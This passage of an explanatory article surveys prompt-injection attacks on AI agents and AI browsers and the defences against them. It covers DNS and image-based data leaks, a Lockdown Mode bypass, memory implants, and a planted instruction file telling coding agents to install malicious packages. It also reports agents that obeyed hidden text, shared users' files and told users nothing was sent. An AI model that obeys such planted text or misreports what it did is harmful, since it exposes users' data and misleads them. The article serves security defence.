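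### Routes the link rule did not cover

OpenAI says the rule is meant only to prevent ChatGPT from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL it loads. The rule doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that a site won't try to manipulate the user. Rehberger also doubted that every developer at OpenAI would know about the rule and apply it to every feature.

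Some later leaks did not use web addresses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from it, but the environment could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates site names into numerical addresses. Looking up a name that contains data sends that data to whoever runs the domain. In a demonstration with a fictional medical assistant, a patient's name and diagnosis reached the researchers' server while ChatGPT told the user it had sent nothing. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

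Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, is harder to reconcile with the January rule. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, ChatGPT automatically loaded images from storage the researchers controlled, and from a link-shortening service that forwarded the request to them. Either the crawler had already recorded those addresses, or the rule did not cover page summaries. Loading the images revealed the user's IP address and when ChatGPT answered, but Permiso did not show that any text from the conversation could be leaked this way. OpenAI first said it could not reproduce the problem, then classed the revised report as not applicable, and finally marked it a duplicate of an earlier one.

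By November 2026 researchers had also found a way past Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outside connections. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point used the feature that previews web pages inside a chat, where pop-up windows opened from a preview could escape its restrictions and send out chat messages. OpenAI fixed this on 18 September. A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs described another flaw in the same feature, which let an attacker take over an account if the victim opened a shared conversation and clicked its preview once.

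### Whether ChatGPT still obeys planted text

None of these fixes to the channel changes how ChatGPT responds to instructions in a document. In Permiso's test, nine months after Zenity's talk, the planted text was disguised as a formatting requirement. ChatGPT summarised the page as the user had asked, then followed the planted text and added a fake security alert with the attacker's link. The user would have had to click the link to be harmed.

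OpenAI has tried to limit what ChatGPT can do when it follows an attacker's instructions. By the time of Radware's tests, ChatGPT could not write to its memory in a chat where it had already used Connectors, and it would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory. It could still use memory first and Connectors afterwards, so Radware planted memory entries through a file that the user shared. One entry was an instruction to read a particular email from the attacker before answering each message. The web addresses were in that email rather than in memory, so ChatGPT could still open them.

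Radware also altered the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice. Checking outgoing addresses could not have prevented this change or Zenity's memory implants. Tenable wrote in November 2025 that prompt injection would probably not get a systematic fix in the near future, and urged vendors to make sure safeguards such as url_safe work properly.

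## What security researchers concluded about deploying agents

If ChatGPT may still obey planted text after every patch, whoever deploys an agent has to plan for the day an attacker fools it. Several speakers at Black Hat in August 2025 approached the problem this way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Outsiders can get text in front of an agent, through an email, a shared file, a support ticket or a web page.
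2. The model inside the agent cannot reliably tell that text from its user's wishes.
3. The agent holds its user's permissions.
4. Therefore an outsider can sometimes borrow those permissions, and safety has to come from limits that hold even when the model obeys the wrong person.

Nobody seriously disputes that agents read outside material and act for the user, since vendors advertise both. People disagree about whether models will learn to recognise planted instructions, and about how much usefulness users should give up in the meantime.

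Bargury distinguishes soft boundaries, which depend on a model's judgement, from hard boundaries, which are limits in ordinary code that hold regardless of the model's output. Training a model to refuse and having a second model screen the text are both soft boundaries. According to SC Media, he recommended hard boundaries after describing the reworded request that had fooled Cursor. Sharbat complained that companies often filter what goes into an agent and what comes out, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools".

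Rich Harang, who spoke alongside Rebecca Lynch in Nvidia's session, offered three rules. Developers should "assume prompt injection" and design the system as though the model will do foolish things. They should expect an attacker to use anything the model can see. Once the model has read an attacker's text, they should distrust everything that follows, because the model reuses what it has read. In Zenity's attack, the third rule would have applied from the moment ChatGPT opened the document. A system built on Harang's rules would have treated the Drive search as possibly the attacker's request, even though it looked like the user's.

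### Taking away one ingredient

Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, published *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* seven weeks before the talk. The article warns users that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

He doesn't believe that filters make the combination safe. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 14 differently worded emails would have about an even chance of getting at least one through, and one who sent 60 would have about a 95% chance.

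ChatGPT with Google Drive connected had all three ingredients. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft of the keys, but each removal would have different side effects.

| What the user or vendor removes | What stops | What an attacker can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data, by disconnecting Google Drive | The search for keys | Steer the conversation, and try to leak whatever is in it or in memory | Answers drawn from the user's own files |
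| Untrusted content, by letting ChatGPT read only trusted people's files | The whole attack, including the memory implants | Plant text through a malicious colleague | Summaries of documents from outside |
| The way out, by blocking outside images and web requests | Delivery of the keys | Trigger the Drive search, plant false memories and give bad advice on screen | Web pictures and live web pages |

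Blocking untrusted content is the most thorough remedy but probably the least practical, since people often want a document summarized because it came from someone else. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove without making the agent far less useful.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve the agent's actions.

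Meta's example is an assistant that manages email. Its developers could let it read only messages from trusted senders, or keep it away from real data. They could also let it send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's permissions may even change partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

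Meta's rule counts an agent's ability to make changes as well as its ability to send messages, so it covers attacks that Willison's test for data theft misses. For example, Zenity's attack on Salesforce Einstein overwrote contact addresses, which did damage before any data left the company.

Zenity's other demonstrations point to two gaps in the rule. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start, but a memory implanted in a tainted session can carry over into a new one, so developers would have to treat stored memories as untrustworthy input. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against false information in an agent's answer, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. But false payment details could lead a Gemini user to pay a supplier's invoice into an attacker's account.

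Bargury welcomed the rule on his blog, writing "Hard boundaries becoming popular!" He added that only months earlier AI labs had been saying prompt injection could be fixed, and that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said so.

### What vendors and governments adopted

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that puts hard limits on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for people at unusual risk, such as executives at prominent organisations. It was at first available only on plans for large businesses, education and healthcare. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that sign up without a sales contract.

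Lockdown Mode restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT. ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests beyond OpenAI's network. The setting turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and blocks network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. It also restricts images in replies, which Zenity used to extract data.

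OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes what remains exposed when the setting is on. Planted text can still reach ChatGPT in an uploaded file or a saved web page and distort its answer. Memory works as before, so Lockdown Mode would not by itself have stopped Zenity's implants. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its network access. On personal accounts, the setting blocks live access to outside services where that conflicts with its protections, but in company workspaces, administrators choose which apps stay on.

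OpenAI advises those administrators not to let an app write anything an attacker might be able to see. In Zenity's attack on Cursor, for example, one way to get the stolen token out was to put it in a comment on the support ticket.

Willison liked the design of Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI model that an attacker could also fool. He inferred that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against someone determined to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, and in the autumn Check Point found a bug that allowed it to be bypassed.

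In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a version of the researchers' argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully repair this one, so organisations should limit the harm it can do. Organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk may need to do the job without a language model. He sees some value in soft measures, such as marking which text is outside data, but warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

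He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once ChatGPT opened the stranger's document, it would have had access only to the files in the victim's Drive that the victim had shared with the stranger. The rule is severe, though, because an assistant that had read an outside email could no longer consult the user's private files to answer it.

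In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NCSC and four other agencies published guidance on the "careful adoption" of agents (CISA, 2026). By August, OpenAI was giving businesses similar advice. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells them to assume that anything an agent reads is untrusted, and to enforce limits outside the model. For example, if an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send. But the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

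The same guide warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards "less governed alternatives". Hard boundaries carry this risk because an employee whose company assistant refuses to open outside documents may upload them to a personal account, where the company can't enforce its controls.

### Whether models are learning to resist

In August 2026 Anthropic announced test results that challenge the claim that models can't tell planted instructions from real ones. It was making auto mode the default in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, software rather than the developer approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to Willison, Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Trajectory Labs kept hidden from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5,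 Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

This result is striking, and much better than Cursor's against Zenity in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a fair number of successful attacks. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. The attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, however, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the upper bound to about 4%, close to the one in twenty that Willison calls a failing grade. Both figures also assume that real attackers would use attacks like those in the test.

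Willison said he would love to believe Anthropic but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package. He could not see how any version of auto mode would catch that, because coding agents routinely install and run packages.

Anthropic's other experiment casts more doubt on human approval as a safeguard. In sessions with 1,053 paid developers, testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. Paid participants may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but Willison found the result believable, since people who have to click "OK" every few steps soon stop reading. Meta's fallback for an agent with all three risky properties is human approval,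 so the most dangerous agents could be the ones relying on this weaker check.

How much the remaining risk matters depends on what the agent can access. A hobbyist whose coding agent can access only one public project might reasonably trust auto mode, but a bank has to expect attackers who will try more than 720 times and study each failure before trying again.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

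Google said that attackers rarely used indirect prompt injection. A year later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for it.

A more concrete case came on 22 October 2026. Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code automatically read and follow certain instruction files in the folder where they start work. David (2026) writes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the file was in the customer's Downloads folder and contained instructions for the agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever says it stopped the agent before any code ran.

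Forever also says that a website can drop such a file onto any visitor's computer. That would make the attack nearly zero-click in the phone-security sense, although someone still has to start an agent in that folder. But David points out that Forever could not determine how the file in this case had arrived, so the discovery doesn't show that criminals are using that route. Forever sells security software and has a reason to stress the alarming possibility.

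Unlike the document in Zenity's attack on ChatGPT, these files are where developers give agents instructions, and the agent is supposed to obey them. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in ordinary documents might still follow instructions in these files. David advises never starting an agent in Downloads, or in any folder the user doesn't control.

One foiled attempt is consistent with Google's "rarely", but it shows that someone outside a research team has tried. The lack of reported losses is only weakly reassuring because, as Zenity notes in *PerplexedBrowser*, a hijacked agent acts on the user's behalf, so many of its actions would look legitimate in a company's logs.

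### AI browsers a year later

Zenity returned to Black Hat in August 2026 with attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants, whose agents read web pages and act in the user's logged-in accounts. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* lists them as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. In the Claude demonstration, the user asked for a summary of an inbox that contained one malicious email. The agent then leaked the user's Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive and helped the attacker take over several accounts, including Slack, whereas the ChatGPT attack a year earlier had yielded a few keys. The Claude agent did this even in a mode that is supposed to ask before acting.

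Zenity had announced a $125 million funding round the same week, according to CTech. Its commercial interest is only a weak reason to doubt the argument. Meta and OpenAI have the opposite incentive but still tell customers not to rely on the model alone, and the NCSC, which also supports the argument, has no product to sell.

In *PleaseFix*, the abstract of a later talk, Bargury (2026) writes that the browsers it discusses rely mainly on safety training, which is a soft boundary. He adds that some also have hard boundaries that "meaningfully made our lives as hackers difficult".

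Zenity used a calendar invitation to make Perplexity's Comet read files on the user's computer and send them out. In one run, Comet displayed a warning after the data had left, and in another it displayed none. Perplexity rated the flaw critical and blocked the agent from opening local files, whatever instructions it received. Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the original attack no longer worked. It praised the fix for treating the agent itself as untrusted, but it also got around the block twice by writing file addresses in forms the filter did not cover.

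Attackers can't persuade a hard boundary to let them through, but it can still have flaws they can exploit. OpenAI's url_safe check was also a limit outside the model, and Zenity passed it by renting space on a domain that OpenAI trusted. Engineers can find a flaw in ordinary code, fix it and test the fix, which they can't do for every possible wording of a request.

OpenAI's August guide recommends putting a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. OpenAI had stopped Atlas from completing purchases, so Zenity had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order. A control closer to the purchase would be a check by Amazon or the card issuer, and OpenAI controls neither company.

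Vendors disagreed about whether these were flaws. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the Atlas findings, that Anthropic had classed the Claude findings as "informative", and that both were still unpatched in August. CTech reported that some companies fixed problems while others argued the behaviour was intended. Anthropic's good results for Claude Code don't contradict Zenity's, because Zenity attacked a different product, Claude in Chrome, and reported the attack about half a year before the Claude Code test.

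Between the two talks, vendors added some hard limits, but they also gave agents access that lets a compromised agent do much more harm. An AI browser is designed to read strangers' pages and act in the user's accounts, so it has every ingredient of the trifecta. Meta's version of a safer browsing agent runs in an isolated browser with none of the user's logins. It can still do research, but it can't read the user's email, accept a meeting or buy anything with a saved card.
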